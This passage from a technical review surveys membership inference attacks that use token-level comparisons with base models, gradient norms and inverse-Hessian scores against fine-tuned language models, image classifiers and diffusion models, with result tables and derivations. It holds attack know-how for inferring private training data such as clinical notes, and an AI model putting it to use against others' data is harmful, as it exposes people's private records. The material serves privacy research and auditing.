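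Ilić and colleagues tested the argument by counting how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up the target's ranking of possible next tokens. For GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, where the target's top guess was wrong, this happened at 69% of positions in members and 52% in non-members. Where the top guess was right, the figures were 32% and 28%. They found the same pattern on news and computer code. But part of the contrast between the two kinds of position is automatic, because a token that the base model already ranked first cannot move up.

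Error positions also only roughly match the tokens with a low probability. A correct token can be the target's top prediction with a probability of only 20%, and EZ-MIA ignores it even though training pushed its probability up strongly. The attack also ignores tokens where training on a member changed the target's top prediction from wrong to right. In a test on a larger GPT-2 model, error positions gave an AUC of 0.895 and the remaining positions 0.797, so the positions that the attack ignores contain some useful evidence.

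### EZ-MIA's results and failures

Ilić and colleagues trained each target model for up to three passes over 10,000 texts of exactly 128 tokens and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 but used LoRA, which leaks less than full fine-tuning, for the larger GPT-J and Llama-2. The table shows the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, with AUC in brackets.

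| Target and dataset | Raw loss | Base-calibrated loss | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 4.1% (0.725) | 5.2% (0.810) | 17.5% (0.899) | 66.3% (0.984) |
| GPT-J, WikiText | 1.7% (0.563) | 2.7% (0.615) | 4.9% (0.763) | 10.7% (0.781) |
| Llama-2, WikiText | 1.7% (0.553) | 2.5% (0.623) | 5.4% (0.780) | 9.4% (0.771) |
| GPT-2, AG News | 2.0% (0.742) | 2.0% (0.773) | 18.1% (0.879) | 39.4% (0.950) |
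| GPT-J, AG News | 2.1% (0.704) | 3.1% (0.828) | 21.6% (0.915) | 42.6% (0.955) |
| Llama-2, AG News | 1.6% (0.691) | 3.8% (0.844) | 15.8% (0.898) | 46.7% (0.961) |
| GPT-2, XSum | 5.5% (0.742) | 14.7% (0.961) | 31.4% (0.927) | 82.6% (0.993) |
| GPT-J, XSum | 1.8% (0.578) | 6.2% (0.787) | 5.6% (0.761) | 19.7% (0.860) |
| Llama-2, XSum | 1.9% (0.579) | 5.5% (0.799) | 5.3% (0.756) | 17.6% (0.840) |

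Calibrating the average loss with the base model raised the AUC in every row, but it often did little for detection. For GPT-2 on AG News, detection was 2.0% with and without calibration. For Llama-2 on the same articles, the AUC rose from 0.691 to 0.844, but detection rose only from 1.6% to 3.8%. EZ-MIA detected 46.7% using the same fine-tuned and base Llama-2 models, which shows that averaging had discarded useful evidence.

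At a false positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA detected 10.1% of members on average and SPV-MIA detected 1.8%. For GPT-2 on XSum, EZ-MIA detected 33.1%. If 1% of the examples in a pool were members, about 77% of those EZ-MIA flagged in this setting would be members.

The gains were much smaller on Enron emails. EZ-MIA had the highest AUC on all four models that Ilić and colleagues tested there, reaching 0.886 on one, but it detected only 1.7% to 3.4% of members at 1% FPR, compared with 1.6% to 2.7% for the base-calibrated loss. People often forward and quote emails, so perhaps some non-members contained passages from emails the target was trained on.

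Length causes a more predictable kind of error. Ilić and colleagues examined the attack's mistakes on XSum articles of varying length, using the larger GPT-2 model. Non-members that the attack wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens and 46 error positions, compared with 363 and 189 for all non-members. A ratio based on so few positions can easily be high by chance. The members it missed were unusually long, averaging 430 tokens compared with 354, and on average the target did worse on them than the base model did. The main results avoid this problem because every text has 128 tokens. For a real archive, it would be better to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

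The choice of positions may matter more than the ratio. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the share of error positions with a positive drop gave an AUC of 0.904, slightly above the 0.895 for P/N. Averaging the drops at those positions gave 0.877. Ilić and colleagues kept the ratio because it is easier to justify in theory. The result still agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the direction of a change is more reliable than its size.

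### Hard tokens, shadow models and diffusion models

HT-MIA (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026, *What Hard Tokens Reveal*) compares the target with the base model only on the tokens to which the target gives the lowest probability. It selects a fifth of the tokens in the text, but at least 20 and at most 30. The score is the share of these tokens that are more probable under the target than under the base model.

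On clinical notes with GPT-2, counting directions over the whole text gave an AUC of 0.685 and detected 2.7% of members at 1% FPR. Using only the hardest tenth of the tokens barely changed the AUC (0.690) but raised detection to 7.0%. Selecting very few tokens made the attack useless at 1% FPR. With five tokens there are only six possible scores, and more than 1% of non-members get the highest one, so no threshold can flag just 1% of them.

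An attacker with enough computing power can also calibrate individual tokens with shadow models. LiRA on a text's average loss ignores which tokens produced that average. Ilić and colleagues cite *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) as parallel work that also finds the total loss inadequate for sequences. That paper adapts LiRA to sequences, so its attack still requires training shadow models.

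Diffusion language models need a different comparison because a token has no single loss under them. Its probability depends on which other words are masked, so an attacker can test the same token many times with different masks. JUMP, Jun and No's attack on these models, relies on the base model about as heavily as WBC does.

### Direct comparisons

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ilić and colleagues tested their attack against the other's, and their results are hard to compare. On GPT-2, WBC did no better than chance on the educational texts, which Chen and colleagues attributed to small models memorising little. Yet EZ-MIA detected 39% to 83% of members on fully fine-tuned GPT-2 models. Model size alone cannot explain the difference, so the datasets or training settings must matter too.

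Jawad and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison. They fully fine-tuned each target for one pass over film reviews (IMDB), Wikipedia articles or one of two collections of clinical notes. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). The loss ratio is the target's average loss divided by the base model's.

| Target and dataset | Loss ratio | WBC | EZ-MIA | HT-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
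| Llama 1B, IMDB | 68.4% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 59.8% |
| Llama 1B, Wikipedia | 4.6% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 1B, Clinicalnotes | 38.8% | 42.0% | 46.9% | 42.5% |
| Llama 1B, Asclepius | 2.7% | 9.6% | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 0.6B, IMDB | 77.2% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 0.6B, Wikipedia | 1.8% | 40.4% | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 0.6B, Clinicalnotes | 28.4% | 37.7% | 43.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 0.6B, Asclepius | 2.5% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 4.8% |

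Of the three token-level attacks, EZ-MIA detected the most members in seven of the twelve combinations, counting those with GPT-2. WBC detected the most in four and HT-MIA in one. Jawad and colleagues' own attack usually came last, which makes the comparison more credible.

The gap between the loss ratio and the three token-level attacks varies far more between datasets than the gaps among those attacks. On Wikipedia, the loss ratio had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.837 but detected less than 5% of members, while all three token-level attacks detected at least 40%. On IMDB, the loss ratio came close to WBC and EZ-MIA and beat HT-MIA. Jawad and colleagues suggest that film reviews use generic words, which makes the hard tokens less distinctive. The reviews may also contain fewer of the domain words that distort an average.

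All three attacks compare probabilities position by position, so the reference must divide text into the same tokens as the target. When Jawad and colleagues paired a Qwen target with a Gemma reference, which uses a different vocabulary, HT-MIA's AUC fell from 0.884 to 0.525. A smaller or older model from the target's own family is a safer substitute. With one such model, the AUC was 0.872, but detection at 1% FPR fell from 38.4% to 27.7%.

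Small differences between the token-level attacks may not hold on other targets. On the Qwen model trained on the Clinicalnotes data, the three attacks had AUCs between 0.881 and 0.898. When Jawad and colleagues retrained this model with two other random seeds, HT-MIA's AUC dropped from 0.884 to about 0.828 both times. HT-MIA still beat the loss ratio with every seed, but they did not include WBC or EZ-MIA in this test.

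## Gradient size as a membership signal

Most of the attacks described so far need only a model's output probabilities. An attacker who has the weights can also compute the gradient of an example's loss, a vector with one entry per parameter. The simplest gradient score is the length of this vector, the gradient norm. A small norm suggests membership, because another training step on an example the model has already trained on usually reduces its loss very little.

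### Why training shrinks members' gradients

A training step on one example changes the parameters θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the step size. For a small step, the loss on that example falls by about η‖g‖², and its gradient becomes roughly g − ηHg, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Along a direction where the loss has positive curvature h, the step multiplies the gradient's component by about 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.1, five passes over the example shrink that component to about 59% of its original size, if no other example moves the parameters.

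Other training examples also move the parameters, which weakens the argument that members should have small gradients. At the end of training, the average gradient over the training set should be near zero, but the individual gradients may be large and cancel out. Suppose a model consists of a single number θ, fitted to the values 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The best θ is 3, and the three gradients are 2, 1 and −3. A new value of 3 has a gradient of zero, which is smaller in size than any member's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's White-Box*, therefore describe the argument from the average gradient as only a loose motivation for testing individual ones.

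The argument is stronger when a network is large enough to fit every training example separately. Once the loss on each member is close to zero, the gradient usually is too. Fine-tuning can reach this point after many passes over a small dataset, but usually not after a single pass.

### The overlap with the loss

At a classifier's output, the gradient norm and the loss measure almost the same thing. The classifier computes a score z_j for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p_j. If c is the correct class, then

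loss = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_k exp(z_k).

Differentiating with respect to z_j gives p_j − e_j, where e_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The squared length of this gradient is

‖p − e‖² = (1 − p_c)² + Σ_{j≠c} p_j².

The wrong classes share a total probability of 1 − p_c. The last sum is largest when one wrong class has all of it, and approaches zero when many classes share it evenly. Therefore

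1 − p_c ≤ ‖p − e‖ ≤ √2 (1 − p_c).

If the correct class has a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. With ten classes, the gradient's length ranges from 0.105, when the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, to 0.141, when one of them has all of it.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Length of the output gradient, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.011 to 0.014 |
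| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.105 to 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.527 to 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.949 to 1.273 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 1.044 to 1.400 |

When the model is confident and right, the loss and the length of the output gradient are nearly interchangeable as scores. Easy non-members therefore have short gradients, which make them look like members, just as their low loss does. The scores diverge when the model is badly wrong, because the gradient's length cannot exceed √2 while the loss has no limit, but neither score would flag those examples as members.

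The parameter gradient of a text's average loss is the average of its tokens' gradients. If the token gradients point in unrelated directions, the average of T of them has a norm about √T times smaller than that of a typical token's gradient. A text of 400 tokens would then have about half the gradient norm of a text of 100 tokens with the same loss. An attacker who uses one threshold for all text lengths could mistake long texts for members.

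### What deeper layers can add

Gradients deeper in the network contain information that the loss does not. By the chain rule, the gradient over the parameters is

g = Jᵀ(p − e),

where J contains the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the parameters. The vector p − e depends only on the output probabilities and the correct label. J depends on how the network processes the particular example.

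The last layer is a simple case. It multiplies a vector of internal features, h, by a matrix W to get the output scores. The gradient with respect to W is (p − e)hᵀ, and its norm is ‖p − e‖ × ‖h‖. If two images have the same loss and their output gradients, p − e, both have norm 0.12, but their feature vectors have norms of 5 and 10, then their last-layer gradient norms are 0.6 and 1.2.

This extra difference helps an attacker only if it is related to membership. If high-contrast images tend to have long feature vectors, the norm will partly measure contrast, which adds another source of false alarms. In *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue for using gradients because, as they correctly point out, two examples with equal loss can have different gradients. Only experiments can show whether that difference reveals membership.

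### From one norm to many features

The parameter-gradient norm covers all the parameters the developer trained, which for a LoRA model are the thin matrices B and A. If G is the gradient with respect to the full matrix W, the gradients with respect to B and A are GAᵀ and BᵀG, so the norm the attacker measures depends on G only through these two products.

The input-embedding norm instead measures how much the loss would change if the vectors representing the input tokens moved slightly. It does not depend on which parameters the developer trained, so an attacker can compute it for both the target and its base model.

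An attacker can also record a separate gradient norm for each layer. The norm can be the Euclidean length, the sum of the entries' absolute values or the largest absolute value. No obvious formula combines these numbers, so the attacker usually trains a classifier on examples whose membership is known.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr took this approach in 2019 by training an attack on the gradients of image classifiers. Wang and colleagues describe that attack as highly effective and add that gradient norms alone correlated strongly with membership. Large language models have far too many parameters for an attacker to train a classifier directly on their gradients, so later attacks use summaries such as the norm of each layer.

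### Pretrained language models

Wang and colleagues tested gradient attacks on pretrained Pythia models. They took 2,000 members from the training portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and 2,000 non-members from the Pile's validation portion. Of the single norms they tried, only the largest entry of the input-embedding gradient worked. On the model with one billion parameters, it had an AUC of 0.667, compared with 0.534 for the loss. But at 1% FPR it detected just one member, while the loss detected 11 and guessing would detect 20.

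Classifiers with many features did much better. Wang and colleagues computed three kinds of gradient norm for each layer and for the input embeddings, which gave about 450 features for the smallest model and 1,170 for the largest. They trained a small neural network on these features from 10,000 known members and 10,000 known non-members. Against the same one-billion-parameter model, this classifier had an AUC of 0.777 and detected 24.3% of new members at 1% FPR.

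The norms also worked better than random projections, which compress the gradient into a few thousand weighted sums of its entries and keep some information about its direction. A simpler classifier, logistic regression, detected 12.6% of members at 1% FPR using the norms and 1.9% using the projections.

The classifiers may have learned differences between members and non-members other than membership itself. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.787 on the model with 1.4 billion parameters, 0.562 at 2.8 billion and 0.783 at 6.9 billion. Memorisation usually grows with model size, so it does not explain the dip. A test using *CheckMIABench*'s split, which relies on the random order of the training data, would show how much of the signal comes from membership.

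A weaker version of the attack does not require the weights. An attacker who can obtain a model's output scores for many prompts can recover its last-layer matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates, and then compute the last layer's gradient in the same coordinates. On the one-billion-parameter model, logistic regression on this gradient had an AUC of 0.694 but detected only 1.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

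### Fine-tuned language models

Wang and colleagues attacked fine-tuned models using losses instead of gradients. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model for one pass over 500 texts, then divided its loss by the base model's loss. This ratio detected 94.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while the fine-tuned model's loss alone detected 5.8%. The small dataset probably explains much of this success, since the loss ratio detected only 3.7% of members when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a larger Pythia model on 10,000 texts.

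Ran and colleagues tested gradient norms on the nine LoRA-fine-tuned target models from their comparison of reference models. The table shows AUCs without a reference model.

| Target and dataset | Loss | Parameter-gradient norm | Input-embedding norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, AG News | 0.648 | 0.669 | 0.650 |
| Llama-2, OAsst | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.567 |
| Llama-2, MedQA | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.624 |
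| Pythia, AG News | 0.620 | 0.626 | 0.630 |
| Pythia, OAsst | 0.508 | 0.533 | 0.547 |
| Pythia, MedQA | 0.579 | 0.590 | 0.602 |
| GPT-2 XL, AG News | 0.558 | 0.568 | 0.581 |
| GPT-2 XL, OAsst | 0.501 | 0.512 | 0.540 |
| GPT-2 XL, MedQA | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.555 |

In every row, the parameter-gradient norm matched or beat the loss, by 0.011 on average, and the input-embedding norm beat the loss, by 0.023 on average. With 512 members per test, most of these differences would mean little individually, but their consistency suggests a small real gain.

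An attacker could usually detect membership better without computing gradients. Min-K%++, which uses only token probabilities, had a higher AUC than either gradient norm on all the Llama-2 and Pythia targets. The input-embedding norm beat it only on GPT-2 XL, with the AG News and OAsst datasets.

### Detection at low false-positive rates

Ran and colleagues reported only AUCs, which leaves open whether gradients would help an attacker who can tolerate few false positives. LiRA's developers had tested this on image classifiers by replacing the model's confidence with its gradient norm. The AUC rose both for LiRA and for an attack with a single threshold, but detection at low false-positive rates did not improve.

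*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) also compares attacks, using image classifiers trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same classes as CIFAR-10). Each attack had to find these members in a pool of 80,000 images, most of which came from other sources. The attacker did not know the training recipe or the share of members, so LiRA's 256 reference models did not match the target. The table shows detection at an FPR of 0.01%, with AUC in brackets.

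| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 0.02% (0.76) | 0.01% (0.89) | 0.01% (0.83) |
| Gradient norm | 0.11% (0.81) | 0.10% (0.93) | 0.09% (0.85) |
| LiRA | 0.55% (0.80) | 7.90% (0.96) | 2.27% (0.88) |
| ImpMIA | 2.76% (0.81) | 14.86% (0.95) | 5.32% (0.87) |

The gradient norm improved on the loss here, but it still identified only about 25 of the 25,000 members. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was slightly higher than LiRA's, but LiRA detected five times as many members. The output-layer calculation suggests why an uncalibrated norm adds so little at a strict threshold. The smallest gradients mostly come from examples the model classifies very confidently, and for those examples the norm closely follows the loss.

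### Diffusion models

Gradients have produced their most striking results on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, the model receives an image with added noise and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction. Pang and colleagues' attack, GSA (gradient attack based on subsampling and aggregation), works as follows:

1. Choose ten evenly spaced noise levels from the model's 1,000.
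2. Add noise to the candidate image at each level and compute the model's loss.
3. Average the ten losses and compute one gradient (GSA1), or compute a gradient at each level and average the resulting norms (GSA2).
4. Record the squared length of the gradient for each layer.
5. Give these numbers to a classifier trained on shadow models, whose members the attacker knows.

Pang and colleagues tested GSA on models trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images or 8,000 ImageNet images, and on a version of the text-to-image model Imagen trained on 30,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO. They also ran the attack with losses in place of gradients. The table shows detection at an FPR of 0.1%.

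| Features | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| GSA1 | 82.9% | 93.7% | 62.7% |
| GSA2 | 58.6% | 74.3% | 97.6% |

This is a far larger advantage than gradients had on LoRA-tuned language models, and several differences could explain it. GSA uses a norm for every layer, while Ran and colleagues used one norm for the whole model. Detection improved as Pang and colleagues added layers, peaking at about 80% of them. GSA also uses shadow models to learn how to combine the norms.

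The targets had also trained for a long time. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models made 400 passes over their 8,000 images. On Imagen, the shadow models were always trained for 200,000 steps. GSA2's accuracy was 84.9% when the target had trained for 400,000 steps and 60.7% when it had trained for 200,000.

Pang and colleagues trained these models from scratch, so the detection rates do not transfer directly to fine-tuned diffusion models. A developer who fine-tunes on a few images for many passes could create similar conditions, but the starting point and the number of trained parameters would differ.

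### Using more than the gradient's length

ImpMIA, the strongest attack in the image-classifier comparison, uses gradients in a different way. It looks for the examples whose gradients can be combined to reproduce the model's weights. The idea comes from a theorem about certain neural networks that classify all their training examples correctly. With further training, the weights approach, up to an overall scale, a combination of the form

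θ = Σ λ_i g_i.

Here g_i is the gradient of example i's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The coefficients λ_i are never negative, and they are positive only for examples closest to the decision boundary.

The attacker computes the margin gradient g_i for every candidate and solves for the coefficients that make the weighted sum of these gradients equal the model's weights. Suppose a model has three weights, (2, 0, 1), and two candidates have margin gradients (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0). The only solution is twice the first gradient plus zero times the second, so the first candidate looks like a member. Real solutions are approximate, and a member far from the decision boundary may get a coefficient near zero.

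ImpMIA requires the target model's weights and a pool of labelled candidates that includes much of the training set, though Golbari and colleagues report that it stays competitive when the pool contains only 10% of the training set. It needs no reference models or knowledge of the training recipe, so it is useful when an attacker cannot train models similar to the target. On CINIC-10, with reference models that matched the target, LiRA detected 7.59% of members at 0.01% FPR, compared with 3.67% for ImpMIA.

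This method is hard to apply to fine-tuned models because gradients from the private examples alone cannot reproduce weights that come mostly from pretraining. An attacker might try to reproduce only the change from the base model's weights, but the theorem does not cover that case.

*LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) changes the input before measuring the gradient. It starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the image until it produces nearly the same internal activations in the target as the candidate does. It then runs an existing membership attack on the new image. The researchers hypothesize that this amplifies differences in how the target represents members and non-members.

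The method worked best with GLiR, an attack that assumes members' and non-members' gradients follow normal distributions with different means but the same covariance. GLiR computes how much more likely a gradient is under the members' distribution than under the non-members'. It can therefore give different scores to two gradients of equal length if they point in different directions. Other attacks rescale gradients with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

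On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, LeakBoost raised AUCs from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. It also increased detection at 1% FPR more than tenfold compared with strong earlier attacks. Kravchik Taub and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the weights and activations, and has extra data from the training distribution. The method depends on adjusting pixels continuously, which an attacker cannot do directly with words.

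### Why attackers seldom calibrate gradients

Since a gradient norm depends on an example's difficulty, reference models should help in principle, but they make a gradient attack computationally demanding. Computing a loss takes one forward pass through the network, while computing a gradient also takes a backward pass, which typically requires about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

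Gradients are also harder to compute in batches than losses. One forward pass can return a separate loss for each text in a batch, but an ordinary backward pass returns only the sum of their gradients. The attacker must process the texts one at a time or use software that keeps their gradients separate. With 10,000 candidates and 64 reference models, the attacker needs 640,000 individual gradients.

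LoRA creates another obstacle, because the base model lacks the LoRA matrices. An attacker could instead use the gradient over the frozen matrices, which both models share, but computing it would take far more memory because those matrices are much larger.

The input-embedding norm avoids this obstacle, but calibrating it with the base model usually lowered the AUC in Ran and colleagues' tests, even though the same calibration improved the loss signal on every target. A difference in scale might explain this. Suppose fine-tuning reduces a member's norm from 10 to 2 and a non-member's from 14 to 3. Subtraction gives the member a score of 8 and the non-member a score of 11, so the non-member looks more like a member. Dividing the base model's norm by the target's would give 5.0 and 4.7, ranking the member higher, but Ran and colleagues calibrated only by subtraction.

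## Whether the weights reveal more than the loss

Gradients improved attacks greatly on diffusion models but only slightly on most fine-tuned language models. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) proved that, under certain assumptions about training, the best possible attack needs only the example's loss and a correction for its difficulty, which suggests that gradients should not help at all.

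### The case for the loss

The proof treats trained weights as random, since a new random seed gives different weights. It assumes that the probability of ending training with weights θ depends only on the total training loss:

probability of θ ∝ exp(−total training loss / T),

where T sets how random the training is. Let p(θ) be the distribution of weights trained on all the other members but not on example x. Adding x to the training set multiplies the density at each θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, x)/T), where ℓ(θ, x) is the loss on x. Dividing by Z(x), the average of this factor over p, makes the total probability 1 again. The attacker compares the two densities at the target's actual weights:

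density with x / density without x = [p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, x)/T) / Z(x)] / p(θ) = exp(−ℓ(θ, x)/T) / Z(x).

The term p(θ) cancels, and with it everything about the weights except the loss on x. Taking logarithms gives

log ratio = [D(x) − ℓ(θ, x)] / T, where D(x) = −T log Z(x).

D(x) is a kind of average of the OUT models' losses on x, weighted toward low losses, so the best score is a calibrated loss. Yeom and colleagues' single threshold is a cruder version that uses the same D(x) for every example.

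Like LiRA, this score depends on the spread of the OUT models' losses as well as their average. If those losses follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then D(x) = m − s²/(2T). Suppose T is 0.25 and the OUT losses average 2 on each of two images, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. D is then 1.98 for the first image and 1.50 for the second. If the target's loss is 1.7 on both, and half of all candidates are members, the first image has a 75% chance of being a member and the second has a 31% chance.

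As recently as 2026, Jebreel and colleagues cited the theorem as a reason to study only black-box attacks. But the cancellation assumes that the attacker knows the other training examples. An attacker who does not know them must average over all the training sets that could have produced the target, and the weights are evidence about which sets are likely. In their practical attacks, Sablayrolles and colleagues avoid this problem by treating D(x) as the same for every possible training set.

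They also tested an attack that uses the weights directly:

score = −(θ − θ₀) · ∇ℓ(θ₀, x),

where θ₀ is the weights of an OUT model. The score is high if the target's weights differ from θ₀ in a direction that lowers the loss on x. On a logistic regression with 400 images, this attack was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold. The result does not contradict the theorem, because for small differences in weights the score equals the OUT model's loss minus the target's, which is the calibrated loss again.

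Sablayrolles and colleagues could not use this score on neural networks, because two separately trained networks can compute the same function with very different weights. A fine-tuned model is easier to compare with its base, because it started as a copy of it. But if fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, the score would reproduce the loss calibrated with the base model.

### How ordinary training breaks the assumption

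*Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) gave an early reason to doubt that a model's outputs are enough to infer membership. Leino and Fredrikson trained a face recogniser on a set that included a photograph of Tony Blair against an unusual pink background. The model identified him by his face in new photographs, but by the background in that training photograph. Another model might identify him in the training photograph from his face, with the same confidence, and an attacker who saw only the outputs could not tell the two models apart.

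Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, challenged the theorem's main assumption. The assumed distribution fits a training procedure that adds equally strong random noise in every direction and shrinks its steps towards zero, while ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) keeps taking steps of a noticeable size. The noise in SGD comes from which examples are in each batch, and it is stronger in directions where the loss is steeper.

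For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and a training loss of ½(100a² + b²), which is lowest when both weights are zero. The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of 0.5, so under the theorem's assumptions training is equally likely to end at either. But under SGD, both the noise and the pull back towards zero are stronger for a, and these effects roughly cancel, so the two weights vary by about the same amount. SGD is therefore much more likely to end at the first point, which is ten times closer to the minimum.

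The probability of the final weights therefore depends on their distance from the minimum as well as on the loss. Adding an example to the training set moves the minimum slightly, so an attacker can ask whether the target's weights are closer to the minimum with the example or without it. Near a minimum, the attacker can estimate this distance from the gradient of the training loss and the Hessian H, because

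θ − minimum ≈ H⁻¹ × gradient.

### The inverse-Hessian attack

Suri and colleagues turned this result into an attack. Without weight decay, which contributes almost nothing in their tests, the score is

score(x) = ℓ(θ, x)/(1 + μ) − (size + alignment)/η,

size = ‖H⁻¹g‖² / n,

alignment = 2 (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g).

Here g is the gradient of the loss on x, G is the sum of the other training examples' gradients divided by n, the number of training examples, η is the learning rate, and μ is the momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The size term measures how far x can move the minimum. The alignment term measures whether x and the other examples pull the weights in the same direction. Suri and colleagues argue that the score usually falls as the loss rises, despite the positive sign on the loss, because the other terms outweigh it.

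For example, the one-number model from the previous section, fitted to the values 1, 2 and 6, settles at θ = 3. Its second derivative is 1, so H⁻¹ changes nothing. For the member 6, g is −3 and the other two gradients add up to 3, so G is 1. The size term is 3 and the alignment term is −6, which gives a score of −3. For the non-member 0, g is 3, but the gradients of the three training values cancel, so G is zero. The size term is again 3 and the alignment term is zero, which gives a score of 3. The two values have the same loss and gradient length, but their scores differ because the training values' gradients cancel only when all of them are included.

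Self-influence, an earlier score that uses the Hessian, cannot separate them, because it equals 9 for both values. *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (Cohen and Giryes, 2022) computes the score as gᵀH⁻¹g, which estimates how much an example's presence in the training set affects its own loss. The attack achieved record results on several image classifiers, but in Golbari and colleagues' tests, a version adapted to augmented training data detected at most 0.05% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, despite AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92.

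The size and alignment terms work much better together than apart. Completing the square gives

size + alignment = n (‖H⁻¹(G + g/n)‖² − ‖H⁻¹G‖²).

For every non-member, G is the gradient of the full training set, so the last term is the same for all of them. The sum cannot fall below −n‖H⁻¹G‖², so non-members' scores have an upper bound if we ignore the small loss term. Members can exceed this bound because G for each member excludes that member's own gradient.

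This fits the results Suri and colleagues got when they tested the terms separately on a smaller version of Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records. At 1% FPR, the size term alone detected 1.0% of members and alignment alone detected 2.6%, but together they detected 17.6%. At 0.1% FPR they still detected 16.7%, so these members scored above about 99.9% of non-members. Adding the loss raised this to 19.0%.

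### Results on small networks

For their main test, Suri and colleagues trained 128 models per dataset, each on a random half of the data, so LiRA had 127 reference models. The models were tiny because the attack needs the full Hessian. They used two-layer networks with 32 hidden units for Purchase-100 and six for FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and a logistic regression for MNIST-Odd (odd versus even handwritten digits). The table shows detection at 0.1% FPR, with AUC in brackets.

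| Dataset | Loss | Self-influence | LiRA | Inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.00% (0.531) | 0.10% (0.531) | 0.98% (0.644) | 7.52% (0.703) |
| FashionMNIST | 0.10% (0.507) | 0.10% (0.507) | 0.63% (0.578) | 0.89% (0.594) |
| MNIST-Odd | 0.09% (0.500) | 0.10% (0.500) | 0.63% (0.568) | 0.51% (0.542) |

The attack detected more than seven times as many members as LiRA on Purchase-100 but slightly fewer on MNIST-Odd. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory, because Suri and colleagues chose the MNIST-Odd model as the one most likely to satisfy its assumptions.

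The attack also needed retuning for a deeper network. It inverts a Hessian, which often has eigenvalues close to zero, and the inversion magnifies any error in those directions. An eigenvalue of 0.001 multiplies errors by 1,000. Adding a damping constant of 0.2 to every eigenvalue reduces this to about five. That constant worked best on the small networks, but on a four-layer network the attack then detected only 0.16% of members at 0.1% FPR. Raising the constant to 0.5 increased detection to 12.1%, compared with 9.1% for LiRA. LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.843 against 0.768. An auditor has no reliable way to choose the constant in advance.

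### The value of knowing the other examples

The attacker in these tests knows every training example except the one in question. The next table shows the results on the smaller version of Purchase-100 when the attacker knew only a random share of the other examples.

| Share of other members known | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 20.1% | 19.1% |
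| 90% | 0.733 | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 0.692 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 0.638 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

LiRA, which uses none of this knowledge, had an AUC of 0.743 on this dataset and detected 9.6% and 2.8% of members. An attacker who knew 80% of the other members would therefore do better with LiRA. The gradient-based attack relies on the imbalance left by one missing gradient, and it fails when a fifth of the gradients are missing. An outsider will rarely know enough of the training set to use it, but a company auditing its own model has the whole set.

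The inverse-Hessian attack's advantage over LiRA might come only from its access to the rest of the training data, so Suri and colleagues tested a loss attack with the same access. For each of 1,000 records, they trained 100 reference models on all the other training data and compared the target model's loss on the record with theirs. This leave-one-out attack had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the inverse-Hessian attack, which suggests that the weights reveal more about membership than the loss does.

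However, LiRA reached 0.767 in the same comparison without knowing the other members. Extra knowledge cannot weaken the best possible attack, so the leave-one-out attack did not make the best use of the loss. It used only OUT models, while LiRA also used IN models. A fairer control would also train models on the full dataset, including the record. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much the best white-box attack gains over the best black-box one.

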